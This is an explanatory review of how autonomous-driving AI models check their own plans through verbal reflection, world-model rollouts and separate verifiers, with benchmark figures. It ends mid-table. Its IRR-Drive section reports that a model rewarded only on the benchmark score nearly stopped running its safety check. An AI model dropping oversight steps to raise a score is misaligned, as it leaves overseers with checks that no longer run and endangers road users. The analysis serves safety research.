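# Self-checking in driving models: whether it catches unsafe plans, and how imagined outcomes go wrong

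## What it means for a driving model to check its own plan

Some AI models that drive cars check their own plans before the car carries them out. They predict what would happen if the car followed the plan, and revise it if the prediction looks bad. Papers usually call this step self-reflection, though self-check is a plainer name. Most planners that learn from recorded driving don't have this step. They generate a path once and pass it straight to the controller, as *DriveVer* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out.

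Suppose a car is travelling along a city street at 30 km/h, and a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step onto a crossing 25 metres ahead. The model first plans to accelerate gently. At one metre per second squared, the car would reach the crossing after 2.6 seconds, at about the moment a pedestrian walking at a normal pace would be in the middle of the lane. A working self-check predicts the collision, classifies the plan as unsafe, and replaces "accelerate" with "brake now, then wait". The model then produces a new path from the revised plan. Braking mildly, at 1.6 metres per second squared, stops the car three metres short of the crossing after a little over five seconds. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving*, compare this process to a human driver picturing what would happen at the current speed and then overriding the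 impulse to carry on.

The model in this scene is a driving vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images and text and outputs language and a trajectory for the car it drives, called the ego vehicle. A trajectory is a list of timed positions over the next few seconds. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) examined NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, an openly released driving VLA that writes a short line of reasoning and then a 6.4-second trajectory.

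Driving models often produce a meta-action, a short verbal instruction for a time interval, between the language and the trajectory. The first plan at the crossing would be "accelerate, 0.0 to 6.4 s", and the revised one "decelerate, 0.0 to 5.3 s; wait, 5.3 to 6.4 s". The model in *Counterfactual VLA* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) drafts and corrects its plans in this format. A meta-action is coarse because many braking curves fit "decelerate", and only some of them stop the car before the crossing.

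A world model is a learned model that predicts how the scene will develop if the ego vehicle takes a given action, whereas a driving VLA chooses an action from the scene. The future that a world model predicts for a plan is called the imagined outcome, which may be words, video or an internal state that no human can read. Many papers call any such prediction "counterfactual", although strictly the word refers to what would have happened in one recorded episode. Checking a plan also requires judging the imagined outcome, because a world model can produce an accurate video of a car hitting a pedestrian without identifying the plan as bad.

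### Three kinds of check

In the simplest arrangement, the driving VLA checks its own plan in words. After the first meta-actions, the same network writes a short passage about their consequences, then corrected meta-actions, then the trajectory. At the crossing, the passage might note that a pedestrian is stepping out and that accelerating leaves no room to stop. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 171 papers, credits this kind of reflection with turning a one-pass explanation into error correction. The survey also notes that generating the extra text causes delay while the car is moving, and therefore suggests reserving reflection for difficult scenes.

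In a second approach, a world model predicts what would happen under each of several candidate trajectories. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), the world model receives the current camera image and one candidate path, and generates a 25-frame video. A scoring function rates each video for collisions, safety margin, progress and comfort, and the system selects the candidate with the highest score. One test used recordings from a research van in Wisconsin, with a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart crossing its path, and the candidates were to continue or to brake. This kind of check only compares candidates, so the selected plan can be no better than the best of them. For that reason, the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends judging a world model by whether it improves the choice of trajectory, not only by how realistic its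 video is.

The remaining option is a separate verifier, a component outside the planner that passes or fails a finished trajectory. Some verifiers follow fixed rules. *DriveReferee* (Yu, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) first predicts a map of the drivable area and the space that other vehicles will occupy. It then simulates the ego vehicle along the planned path and checks its four corners and centre against the map at every step. If any of these points leaves the road, enters occupied space or comes within 0.4 metres of doing so, the planner samples a second trajectory and the verifier compares the two. *AutoAgent0* (2026) also uses fixed criteria, and when no proposed trajectory meets them, it generates recovery manoeuvres and tests those too. A verifier can also be a learned network. DriveVer is a small one, with 34 million parameters, and takes 80 milliseconds per trajectory. It estimates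 whether the plan needs correction and, if that estimate exceeds a threshold, shifts the whole path in a direction learned from human driving.

Some systems combine these approaches. The model of Wang and colleagues plans half a second ahead, generates a predicted camera image for that moment, and reasons about the image before producing its final three-second trajectory. *Intend, Reflect, Refine* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with a predicted view from above, which preserves distances better than a sentence does.

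### Catches, misses and false alarms

Grading a check requires a standard of safety that is independent of the check. *Drive the Thoughts* provides a usable one: its human annotators judged a manoeuvre unsafe if it would make a collision unavoidable, put other road users or the car at significant risk, take the car off the road or break a safety-related traffic law. Automatic benchmarks use narrower standards, typically whether the car collides or leaves the road within a few simulated seconds. A check judged against any such standard can produce the following results.

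| Result | First plan | What the check does | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | Unsafe | Flags or repairs it | "Accelerate" becomes "decelerate, then wait" |
| Miss | Unsafe | Lets it stand, or fails to repair it | The car accelerates towards the pedestrian |
| False alarm | Safe | Flags it as unsafe | The pavement is empty, and the check reports a pedestrian |
| Harmful correction | Safe, or better than its replacement | Makes it worse | The car brakes hard for nobody, with traffic close behind |

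The catch rate is the share of unsafe plans that the check flags or repairs, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe plans that it flags. A flag alone may count as a catch if it hands control to a fallback system. If the model instead drives its own revised plan, a flag followed by an unsafe revision is a miss.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on what the system does in response. DriveReferee raises an alarm in 34.3% of scenes, but the complete system's plans fail the benchmark's collision or road test in only about 2%, so most of the alarms must be for plans that would have passed. This rate is tolerable because an alarm only makes the planner draw one more trajectory, but it would be too high if every alarm made the car brake.

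Corrections can also make a plan worse. On a planner trained only to imitate human driving, DriveReferee repaired a collision or road failure in 53 scenes and introduced such a failure in 9. He and colleagues tested what happens when DriveVer corrects every plan, by switching off the part that decides whether a plan needs correcting. DrivoR, the strongest planner they tested, scored 93.7 without a verifier, 93.8 with selective correction, and 93.5 when every plan was corrected. The differences are small, but they make sense, because most changes to an already good plan make it worse.

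Even a verifier with explicit rules misses many unsafe plans. Yu and colleagues gave DriveReferee the true map instead of its predicted one and compared its verdicts with those of the benchmark's official evaluator. DriveReferee flagged 79% of the trajectories that failed the collision test and 63% of those that left the road. Its collision flags were correct 93% of the time, and its off-road flags 99.5% of the time. However, the sample came from scenes in which the planner had already failed. Unsafe plans are rare in ordinary traffic, so a smaller share of the flags would be correct there.

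### How tests score a plan

Open-loop testing compares a plan with a recording but never carries it out, so the plan doesn't affect what the model sees next. Closed-loop testing carries out the plan, usually in a simulator, and the model plans again from wherever the car ends up, so small errors can accumulate over a route. Closed-loop tests are closer to real driving, but they are slow and expensive, and most published results on self-checking are open-loop.

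The most common open-loop measure is displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. In a variant called minADE, the model predicts several paths and only the closest one counts. If six paths lie on average 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.6 metres from the human's, the minADE is 0.7 metres, although the mean over all six is 1.5. Lower is better, but minADE makes the model look better than it is, because the car can drive only one path and can't know in advance which will be closest to the human's. Displacement error also doesn't measure safety. A path that stops a metre too late can be fatal even if it is close to the human's, and a path far from the human's may be harmless if it only passes a pedestrian on the other side.

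*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that scores consequences instead. The model sees a real recorded scene, submits one trajectory of four seconds, and receives no further input. A simulator drives the ego vehicle along that trajectory and computes the PDMS (predictive driver model score):

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC, no at-fault collision, is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 0 if it hits another road user. DAC, drivable area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise. EP measures progress along the route relative to what a rule-based planner could safely achieve, TTC drops to 0 if the time to collision ever becomes too short, and C rates comfort. Because the first two terms multiply everything else, the accelerating plan at the crossing scores 0 however much progress it makes. A braking plan with half the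 possible progress and full scores on the other terms gets (2.5 + 5 + 2) / 12, or 0.79. Papers often multiply the result by 100. On that scale, human drivers score 95 on the benchmark's selected scenes, and a car that holds its speed and heading scores 22.

The other road users in NAVSIM repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. A pedestrian who crossed because the human driver slowed down will still cross in front of a model that accelerates. Several papers on self-checking, including those by Chen and colleagues and He and colleagues, nevertheless call PDMS a closed-loop score. *S2Planner* (2026) more accurately describes it as a measure of one proposed trajectory under a fixed future.

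*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners with both open-loop and closed-loop scores. Displacement error had no significant relation to the closed-loop score across seven planners. PDMS, the NAVSIM score, ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as the closed-loop score, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The main exception was SafeDrive, a cautious planner with the best collision score of the eight. It came third on PDMS but fifth on the closed-loop test, which penalizes slow driving. A self-check that mostly teaches the car to brake could likewise help more on NAVSIM than in closed-loop driving. Eight planners is also a small sample, and a correlation across whole planners is weak evidence that a one-point PDMS gain from adding a check would carry over to closed-loop driving.

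### The chain behind a catch

A single score hides how a check works, because a catch depends on several things going right in succession. When a driving VLA checks itself in words, there are four:

1. The model decides to check. Many models skip the step in scenes that look simple, to save time.
2. It imagines the harm, here that the car and the pedestrian will meet.
3. It changes the plan correctly. "Change lane" would be a response to the danger, but the wrong one.
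4. The trajectory follows the change. The new meta-action is only text until the path actually slows down.

Suppose, using invented figures, that these four links hold 80, 80, 90 and 90% of the time, with each rate counting only the cases in which the earlier links held. Of 1,000 unsafe plans, the model checks 800, foresees the harm in 640, finds the right correction for 576, and produces a matching trajectory for about 518. Even with these fairly high rates at each link, the model catches only about 52% of unsafe plans, and nearly half go uncorrected. With the other rates unchanged, a perfect fourth link would raise the catch rate to only 58%, while always checking would raise it to 65%.

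Each rate needs its condition because the links tend to fail together. A model that has missed the pedestrian has nothing to trigger a check, and would predict no collision if it ran one. An evaluator who measures each link on a different set of scenes and multiplies the results can therefore get an estimate well above or below the true catch rate.

In Alpamayo 1.5, the final step from stated reasoning to trajectory often fails. Yu and colleagues took 100 cases in which the model's stated reasoning was sound and found that the trajectory departed from it in 26. Of those 26 trajectories, 27% were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that followed the reasoning.

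World models that choose between candidate trajectories, and verifiers that test finished ones, largely avoid this problem because they approve the trajectory itself. But they depend on which alternatives are available. If every candidate at the crossing hits the pedestrian, picking the one with the highest score still selects an unsafe plan.

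## How driving models are taught to revise their plans, and what revision gains

Recordings of human driving contain many good plans and very few bad ones, so a model trained only to imitate them gets no practice correcting bad plans. Teaching revision requires examples that pair a flawed plan with a better one, usually with a reason for the change. Developers generally get the flawed plans by running the model on recorded scenes and keeping the scenes where it plans badly. The extra training may improve the model's first plans, and the self-check may repair bad ones while the car is driving. Published results often don't separate these two effects.

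The best-documented example is Counterfactual VLA (CF-VLA), which Peng and colleagues released in December 2025 and presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026.

### How CF-VLA writes and corrects a plan

CF-VLA is a small model with about three billion parameters. It takes in two seconds of video from two forward-facing cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, plus the car's motion over the past 1.6 seconds. It first writes meta-actions for the next 6.4 seconds in up to three groups: speed (such as "accelerate" or "wait"), steering (such as "left turn") and lane (such as "keep lane"). For each group, it divides the whole period into timed intervals.

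The next word determines whether the model checks its plan. If it writes "Action:", it goes straight to the trajectory. If it writes "Thinking:", it first writes a short paragraph on what is wrong with the meta-actions, then a corrected set, before giving the trajectory. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the model first plans for the car to accelerate towards a roundabout while a pedestrian is crossing. It then writes that this risks a collision, and corrects the plan so that the car slows down and waits.

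Nothing in this loop calculates whether the car will hit anything. The imagined outcome is whatever the paragraph predicts.

### Finding plans worth correcting

CF-VLA's training begins with 80,000 hours of ordinary driving from 25 countries. For 3,000 of those hours, Peng and colleagues used fixed rules to convert the human driver's motion into meta-actions, which they treat as the expert's plan. A model trained on both sets, with no self-check, is the starting point for CF-VLA and its fairest baseline.

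The examples of revision come from a pipeline with three stages, called rollout, filter and label. In the rollout, the starting model plans each training scene in two ways, producing six trajectories each time. First it writes its own meta-actions and follows them. Then it receives the expert's meta-actions and only has to produce the trajectory. The filter keeps a scene if it meets both of these conditions:

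- minADE with the expert's meta-actions < minADE with the model's own
- minADE with the model's own meta-actions > 0.5

Suppose the closest of the six trajectories is 1.8 metres from the human's path when the model uses its own meta-actions, and 0.6 metres when it uses the expert's. The scene qualifies, because better meta-actions would have removed most of the error. A scene that goes from 0.4 to 0.2 metres doesn't qualify, because the model already handles it well. A scene that goes from 1.8 to 2.1 metres doesn't qualify either, because the model's meta-actions weren't the cause of the error.

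The filter selects plans by how much they differ from the human driver's, not by how dangerous they are, so it can select a plan that crawls along an empty road and may miss one that stops slightly too late at a crossing. The model therefore learns to correct plans that differ from the human's, only some of which are unsafe. The examples that Peng and colleagues published include two revisions that seem reasonable but do not repair an unsafe plan. One shortens an unnecessarily long deceleration, and the other speeds up through a green light.

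For each selected scene, a larger model with 72 billion parameters writes the paragraph of criticism. This teacher receives the video, the flawed meta-actions and the expert's meta-actions. It is prompted to explain in at most 80 words why the flawed plan is worse, and to cite a visible cue for every correction. It is also told not to mention the expert's plan, because the criticism will sit between the wrong plan and the right one in a training example and mustn't give away the answer. The pipeline yields about 200,000 such examples. CF-VLA is trained to write the criticism, the corrected meta-actions and the trajectory, but not the flawed first plan, so that it doesn't learn to make the same mistakes.

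CF-VLA learns to choose between "Thinking:" and "Action:" without separate training. It trains on the selected scenes and ordinary ones together, under the same prompt, with "Thinking:" after the first plan in the selected scenes and "Action:" after it in the rest. The finished versions check between 8 and 22% of their plans, most often in difficult scenes such as turns, lane changes and encounters with pedestrians, and rarely when following another car. But the choice of this one word is the only detection step, so a model that is confident in a bad plan can skip the check.

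### A teacher that knows the answer

A teacher model that already has the right answer may reason backwards from it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*. They had a large vision-language model explain and choose a manoeuvre twice for each of 100 scenes in which the human driver did something demanding, such as braking hard or turning sharply. The two prompts were identical except that one included the car's recorded path over the next five seconds.

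Two annotators rated the explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them. They found severe hallucinations in 50.0% of those written with the recorded path and 29.0% of those written without it. A hallucination counted as severe if it was an invented object, event or traffic control that mattered to the decision. In one case, the teacher justified a turn by citing a mandatory-turn sign that didn't exist. In direct comparisons, the annotators preferred the explanation written without the path 60.5% of the time and the one written with it 24.0% of the time.

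CF-VLA's teacher is in a similar position, but a worse one in one respect. Huang and colleagues' teacher had the answer in its prompt but was asked to reach a decision from the scene, while CF-VLA's teacher has to argue that the expert's plan is better. On the other hand, CF-VLA's teacher is given coarse meta-actions instead of exact positions, must cite a visible cue, and can compare the answer with a specific wrong plan. The teacher models also differ, and Peng and colleagues don't report how many of their explanations contain hallucinations. The 50% figure therefore shows that the risk is real, but can't be used to estimate its size in CF-VLA.

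Even when the reason in a training example is invented, the corrected plan is still the human's, so the example doesn't teach the wrong manoeuvre for that scene. The harm would come on the road, where the model has no expert plan to work back from, so it writes the reason first and derives the new plan from it. If it has learned to write plausible reasons that don't match the scene, it may change plans that were fine.

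One remedy is to have the model decide on a manoeuvre before it sees any candidate trajectories. Huang and colleagues asked an untrained eight-billion-parameter model to pick the candidate closest to the recorded path. It chose correctly 28.1% of the time when it saw the candidates from the start, and 56.6% of the time when it decided on a manoeuvre first.

Another remedy is to take the reason from a simulator. *RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replays each failed trajectory and records when the first collision happens, what the car hits, and where that object appears in the camera image. It discards the example if it can't locate the object in the image. This kind of diagnosis can't include an imaginary sign, but it covers only collisions and departures from the road, while a written criticism can address anything in the scene.

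### The gain depends on the baseline

Peng and colleagues report that CF-VLA has 20.5% fewer collisions and 17.6% lower trajectory error than a model that produces trajectories without meta-actions. The gains are smaller against models that more closely resemble CF-VLA. In the table below, "round 2" is a version that went through the pipeline again, with new mistakes collected from the first CF-VLA. Some versions also receive the route as input, in the form of 20 points over the next 80 metres.

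| Model | Route given | Collision rate | minADE | Plans checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | No | 2.44% | 0.928 | None |
| Meta-actions, no check | No | 2.24% | 0.841 | None |
| Meta-actions and reasoning, no revision | No | 2.06% | 0.802 | None |
| CF-VLA, round 1 | No | 1.91% | 0.765 | 14.8% |
| CF-VLA, round 2 | No | 1.94% | 0.765 | 8.3% |
| Meta-actions, no check | Yes | 1.96% | 0.726 | None |
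| CF-VLA, round 1 | Yes | 1.77% | 0.671 | 21.9% |
| CF-VLA, round 2 | Yes | 1.74% | 0.681 | 12.3% |

Meta-actions alone account for 0.20 of the 0.50 percentage points in the headline fall in collisions, from 2.44 to 1.94%. Compared with the matched model with meta-actions, the best CF-VLA without a route reduces collisions from 2.24 to 1.91%, or by about 15%. With a route, collisions fall from 1.96 to 1.74%, or by about 11%. The model in the third row writes reasoning for every plan but never revises one, and CF-VLA's advantage over it is only 0.15 percentage points.

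A collision here means that a predicted trajectory would cross another road user's recorded one within five seconds. The test is open-loop, and other groups can't repeat it because the data are private. With 73,000 validation samples, the differences are probably not due to which scenes happened to be in the test. But Peng and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

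None of these figures is a catch rate. The paper doesn't report how many first plans were unsafe, how many of those the model checked, or how many ended up safe. It also doesn't report how many safe plans became unsafe through revision. The fall from 22.4 to 19.1 collisions per thousand trajectories could come from a check that repairs a few plans and harms none, or from one that repairs many and harms nearly as many. It could also come entirely from better first plans.

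### How much of the gain needs the check

To measure how much the check contributes, Peng and colleagues set the word that follows CF-VLA's first meta-actions. "Action:" makes the model skip the check, and "Thinking:" makes it check every plan. The next table shows the results without a route. Agreement is the overlap between the model's meta-actions and the expert's, where 1 is a perfect match, and an arrow marks the change from the first plan to the revised one.

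| Version | minADE | Average error of all six paths | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with meta-actions | 0.8411 | 1.6216 | 0.9169 |
| Baseline retrained on the selected scenes | 0.7906 | 1.504 | 0.9128 |
| CF-VLA, never checks | 0.7897 | 1.4890 | 0.9133 |
| CF-VLA, free to choose | 0.7650 | 1.5606 | 0.9153 → 0.9212 |
| CF-VLA, always checks | 0.9319 | 2.1144 | 0.9132 → 0.8565 |
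| Baseline given the expert's meta-actions | 0.4831 | 0.9968 | 1.0 |

CF-VLA improves on the baseline's minADE by 0.076 when it can choose whether to check its plan, and by 0.051 when it can't check at all, so about two thirds of the gain needs no check at run time. Most of the improvement seems to come from extra practice on scenes that had been hard for the model, rather than from learning to write criticism. The model in the second row trained on the same selected scenes with the criticism removed, and it does almost as well as CF-VLA without checking.

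The remaining third does depend on the check, but only if minADE, which counts only the path closest to the human's, is the right measure. The average error of all six paths is a better guide for a car, which can drive only one, and it is about 5% higher when CF-VLA is free to check than when it can't. A likely explanation is that revision spreads the paths out, so some land closer to the human's path and others further away.

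This test also leaves out collision rates, so the published results can't rule out that CF-VLA's lower collision rate comes entirely from its training.

When the model checks every plan, minADE rises above the baseline's and agreement with the expert falls from 0.9132 to 0.8565, so the average revision makes the meta-actions worse. A plausible reason is that the training data included "Thinking:" only after plans that the filter had selected as flawed, and the paragraph that followed nearly always described a fault. The model learned to repair bad plans but saw few examples of good plans being left unchanged. Once it has written "Thinking:", it is therefore likely to change the plan whether or not the plan needs it.

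Checking more often doesn't reliably help when the model decides for itself when to check, either. Peng and colleagues trained one second-round version on the criticism from both rounds and another on only the newer set. The first checked 29.9% of its plans and had a collision rate of 1.76%, compared with 12.3% and 1.74% for the second. They also trained a model on criticism generated for every labelled scene, without the filter. It checked two thirds of its plans, and its minADE was slightly worse, at 0.681 against the filtered model's 0.671. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that the filter is essential, but the unfiltered model had a lower average error, at 1.419 against 1.457.

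In the last row of the table, the baseline uses the expert's meta-actions and its minADE falls by about 43%, to 0.4831, so nearly half of its error comes from choosing the wrong meta-actions. CF-VLA achieves about a fifth of that reduction. No check could achieve all of it, because the expert's meta-actions come from the recorded drive and show, to a tenth of a second, when the human braked or turned.

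### Corrections that make a plan worse

Peng and colleagues give eight worked examples in their supplement and present two as failures. In one of the failures, the car is on a straight road with several lanes and moderate traffic. The model first plans to keep the car's speed and lane, as the human driver did. It then criticizes this plan, claiming that the left lane looks less congested. The revised plan moves left between 0.2 and 4.3 seconds, and the trajectory drifts into the next lane. Nothing was wrong with the first plan, and both of the model's cameras face forward, so it couldn't have seen a car approaching from behind in the lane it was entering.

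In the other failure, the car is standing still while another vehicle cuts in ahead. In the first plan, the car waits 3.1 seconds and then accelerates, whereas the human driver waited 4.5 seconds. The model criticizes this plan on the grounds that the light is red, and in the revised plan the car waits for the full 6.4 seconds. Peng and colleagues explain that the model attributed the wait to the traffic light when the real reason was the vehicle in front. It's less clear that this correction did any harm. Under the first plan, the car would have set off 1.4 seconds before the human did, and the paper doesn't establish whether that was safe, so the revised plan may have been the safer one.

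The two errors would also have different consequences on the road. A car that replans several times a second can abandon an unnecessary wait as soon as a later plan is better, but a lane change that begins after 0.2 seconds may be under way before the model plans again.

In two of the six examples presented as successes, the revision makes a similar error by adding or lengthening a left lane change that the human driver didn't make. Peng and colleagues count them as successes because the final trajectory stays close to the human's, which suggests that it didn't fully follow the revised meta-actions. Judged by meta-actions, three of the eight examples contain an unneeded lane change. Eight hand-picked examples can't show how often this happens, but the number of harmful corrections among them depends on whether the evaluator grades the meta-actions or the trajectory.

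### Predicting a map before revising

IRR-Drive, a model from Chen and colleagues, revises its plan using a predicted overhead view of the scene. It first writes an intention and generates an overhead map of how the scene would look if the car followed it. It then comments on the map, refines the intention and produces the trajectory.

To build training examples, Chen and colleagues ran a basic planner on NAVSIM's training scenes, scored its plans, and kept the 4,000 lowest-scoring scenes as the difficult ones. For each scene, NAVSIM's simulator drew the future map that the planner's trajectory would produce. A vision-language model, acting as the teacher, then wrote a criticism from the trajectory, the map and the score. Because its input includes the flawed plan's outcome, the criticism can describe specific consequences, such as a collision shown on the map. CF-VLA's teacher is given only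 what the human did instead. The corrected plan in Chen and colleagues' examples is still the human driver's trajectory.

The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out plans and is rewarded for good ones. The reward combines the PDMS, the distance between the plan's endpoint and the human driver's, and a term for checking at the right times. This term discourages checking in easy scenes and lets the model skip the check in difficult scenes only if its plan scores above 0.92.

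The finished IRR-Drive model checks its plan in 20.6% of test scenes. Its PDMS of 91.3 comes mainly from fast progress. It scores 88.5 for progress, 98.0 for avoiding collisions and 93.7 for time to collision, while ELF-VLA, a rival with a PDMS of 91.0, scores 85.3, 98.9 and 96.0. IRR-Drive therefore loses nearly twice as many points to collisions, 2.0 against 1.1, but still has the higher total. On the second version of NAVSIM, which adds further terms to the score, it has the highest total and the lowest score for avoiding collisions of the eleven systems that Chen and colleagues list.

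Chen and colleagues used ablations to trace this pattern to the reinforcement learning. Before that stage, the model had a PDMS of 87.6, with scores of 98.6 for collisions, 95.4 for time to collision and 81.1 for progress. Reinforcement learning made it faster and better at staying on the road, but slightly worse at avoiding collisions. When the researchers rewarded the PDMS alone, the model nearly stopped checking, with the share of scenes with a check falling from 11.1% to 1.9%, while the PDMS rose to 88.9. Because the model could raise its score without checking, it took a separate reward to make checking worthwhile.

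Chen and colleagues also trained one version that always checks and one that never does. Always checking raises the PDMS by only 0.2 and doubles the average runtime, from 1.46 to 3.03 seconds. Checking makes the car more cautious. Its time-to-collision score rises from 93.4 to 95.2, but its progress score falls from 87.6 to 86.2, and the two changes nearly cancel in the total. The selective version has the best PDMS of the three, but its time-to-collision score of 93.7 is close to that of the version that never checks.

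The content of the check matters more than this comparison suggests. After reinforcement learning, a model trained with neither written criticism nor a map reached 89.9, versions with only one of them reached 90.5 and 90.6, and the full model with both reached 91.3. Before reinforcement learning, the full model's lead was 0.3 points. As with CF-VLA, some of the benefit may come from training the model to predict consequences, whether or not it predicts them while driving.

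IRR-Drive is also too slow for the situations in which a check matters most. The selective version takes 1.7 seconds on average, during which a car at 30 km/h covers 14 metres. The version that always checks takes 3.03 seconds, during which the car covers 25 metres, the entire distance to the crossing in the earlier example. These times come from a data-centre processor. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model isn't yet suitable for real-time use.

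### Repairing the path point by point

A model can also revise its path without writing anything. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Diffusion for Reflective Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, present ReflectDrive, which represents a trajectory as a series of positions on a grid. The model can blank out any of these positions and fill them in again to fit the rest, much as a language model can fill in missing words. Revision works as follows:

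1. The model proposes up to three endpoints and drafts a path to each, and a scoring function selects the best.
2. A safety scorer finds the first point on that path where the car would collide or leave the road.
3. A search tries nearby grid positions and fixes the point at the safest suitable one.
4. The model fills in the surrounding path to fit the fixed point.

The process repeats until the path passes or the model has made ten attempts. Most paths need one to three.

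ReflectDrive combines a model that can make repairs with a separate verifier, a set of safety-scoring rules outside the model. These rules use the same terms and weights as the PDMS, so the check optimizes almost exactly what the benchmark measures. The improvement might be smaller on a test that defines safety differently.

ReflectDrive has a PDMS of 84.8 without revision and 91.1 with it. For the second figure, the scorer assumes that all other road users keep moving at a constant speed. When Li and colleagues instead gave the scorer the other road users' true future movements, which no real car can know, the PDMS rose to 94.7, almost the same as the human drivers' 94.8. The time-to-collision score rose from 93.5 to 99.1. The score for staying on the road barely changed, from 99.3 to 99.5, because it doesn't depend on how other road users move. The repair method works well when the imagined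 outcome is right, so most of the remaining failures come from not knowing what other road users will do.

ReflectDrive's ablations show the same trade-off between progress and safety as in IRR-Drive. With repair alone, ReflectDrive has a PDMS of 90.3 and a time-to-collision score of 94.8. Adding the choice of endpoints raises the progress score from 84.1 to 86.9 and the PDMS to 91.1, but lowers the time-to-collision score to 93.5 and the collision score from 98.1 to 97.7.

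Repair sometimes fails outright. In narrow spaces the path can oscillate, with one correction taking it off the road and the next taking it back towards a collision. In other cases the path moves in the wrong direction, because the score doesn't depend on where the car is meant to go. Better endpoints would help with some failures, since the search covers only a small area and can't turn one manoeuvre into another.

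In *ReflectDrive-2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove the external scorer and train the model to edit its own path. They distort the speed or direction of human trajectories and train the model to restore the originals. The model learns to undo typical errors, but it doesn't predict the consequences of a plan or judge whether the plan is dangerous. After this training, editing at run time raises the PDMS by at most 0.3.

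Wang and colleagues then train drafting and editing together with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the edited path. Editing now adds 1.9 points, bringing the final PDMS to 91.0. Planning takes about 30 milliseconds on a processor designed for cars, so revision needn't be slow. The 1.9 points may overstate what editing contributes, though, because the reward never scores the draft on its own. The model learns to produce drafts that improve when edited, so the drafts are worse than they might be when the editor is removed. A fairer comparison would be with a model that received the same reinforcement learning for drafting alone.

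### Learning from failures without a check

RefineDrive uses revision only in training. Sun and colleagues show the model one of its own failed trajectories and train it to write the simulator-based diagnosis and a corrected path. On the road, the model plans only once, with no failed trajectory to diagnose or correct.

To correct a failed path, Sun and colleagues search a collection of human trajectories for one that is close to it and would be safe in the current scene, beginning with those that have a similar pattern of motion. They argue that a failed plan is often mostly right, and that replacing it with the path the human drove in that scene teaches unnecessary changes. CF-VLA and IRR-Drive both use the human's path as the correction, which may be one reason CF-VLA sometimes changes plans that were already good. Reinforcement learning then gives any path that passes the collision, road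 and time-to-collision tests a reward of at least 2, and any path that fails one of them at most 1, however much progress it makes.

| Model | Revises while driving | Collisions avoided | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRR-Drive before reinforcement learning | In 11.1% of scenes | 98.6 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.6 |
| IRR-Drive | In 20.6% of scenes | 98.0 | 93.7 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
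| ReflectDrive without revision | No | 96.9 | 92.2 | 79.0 | 84.8 |
| ReflectDrive | When a point fails | 97.7 | 93.5 | 86.9 | 91.1 |
| RefineDrive before failure training | No | 98.6 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| RefineDrive | No | 98.7 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

IRR-Drive and RefineDrive started from almost identical scores, and RefineDrive, which has no check, finished slightly ahead. It also improved its progress without giving up safety. The two use different base models and rewards, so the comparison doesn't prove that checking is useless, but it does mean that a PDMS above 91 is not evidence of a working check. RefineDrive has no alternative when its only plan is unsafe, and its collision score of 98.7 shows that this still happens.

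## Errors that the plan and the check share

A self-check works best when a model has interpreted the scene correctly but chosen a bad manoeuvre. If the model has misread the scene, the plan and the check share the same mistake. Suppose a pedestrian at a crossing is standing close to a parked van, and the model detects the two as one object. It plans to accelerate. It then predicts that the car will pass a parked van and an empty crossing, so it approves the plan. Better reasoning wouldn't change the approval, because it follows correctly from the misread scene.

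### How the overlap arises

The plan and the check usually rely on the same camera images. If low sun washes out a pedestrian, no further processing of those images will recover what the cameras didn't record.

A driving VLA also tends to use the same features for planning and checking. Features are the numbers a network first converts an image into, and the conversion discards a lot of detail. For example, DriveVer's encoder reduces four camera images to 64 short lists of numbers (He et al.). If an encoder merges the pedestrian with the van, every later step works with the merged object.

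Networks that share no parameters can still make similar errors if their training data has the same gaps. Two networks trained on thousands of ordinary buses and hardly any articulated ones, for example, are likely to make similar mistakes about how an articulated bus moves. NAVSIM computes its scores as if other road users never react to the ego vehicle, so a planner and a checker trained on those scores both learn that assumption.

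Even so, a check can catch some oversights. The features may contain the pedestrian whom the first plan ignored, and a check of one particular path may give more weight to whatever is standing on it. But a check that uses the same features can't supply information that never reached the model.

### Why confidence and agreement don't expose shared errors

CF-VLA uses the same representation of the scene to plan and to choose whether to check the plan. If that representation omits the pedestrian, the scene looks like an ordinary empty street, so the model is likely to skip the check. Any trigger based on the model's own uncertainty has this weakness, because it misses errors the model makes confidently. Checking every plan would prevent skipped checks, but in this scene the check would still find nothing wrong.

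Another option is to have the model answer several times and treat disagreement as a warning. This works when errors vary from one answer to the next. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model overlooks the pedestrian in 20% of scenes like this one. If five answers were independent, all five would overlook the pedestrian in only 0.03% of scenes (0.2 to the fifth power), and disagreement would reveal nearly all the errors. But the five answers start from the same features and differ only in the random choices the model makes while writing them. If the fault is in the features, all five overlook the pedestrian in the same 20% of scenes, and their agreement looks like confirmation. A mistake that a model repeats when it answers again or checks itself is called a self-consistent error.

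### The catch rate depends on the mix of errors

Suppose a model produces 1,000 unsafe plans. Half come from poor planning in scenes the model has read correctly, and the check catches 90% of those. The other half come from misread scenes, and the check catches only 10% of those. These figures are also invented.

| Cause of the unsafe plan | Plans | Caught | Missed |
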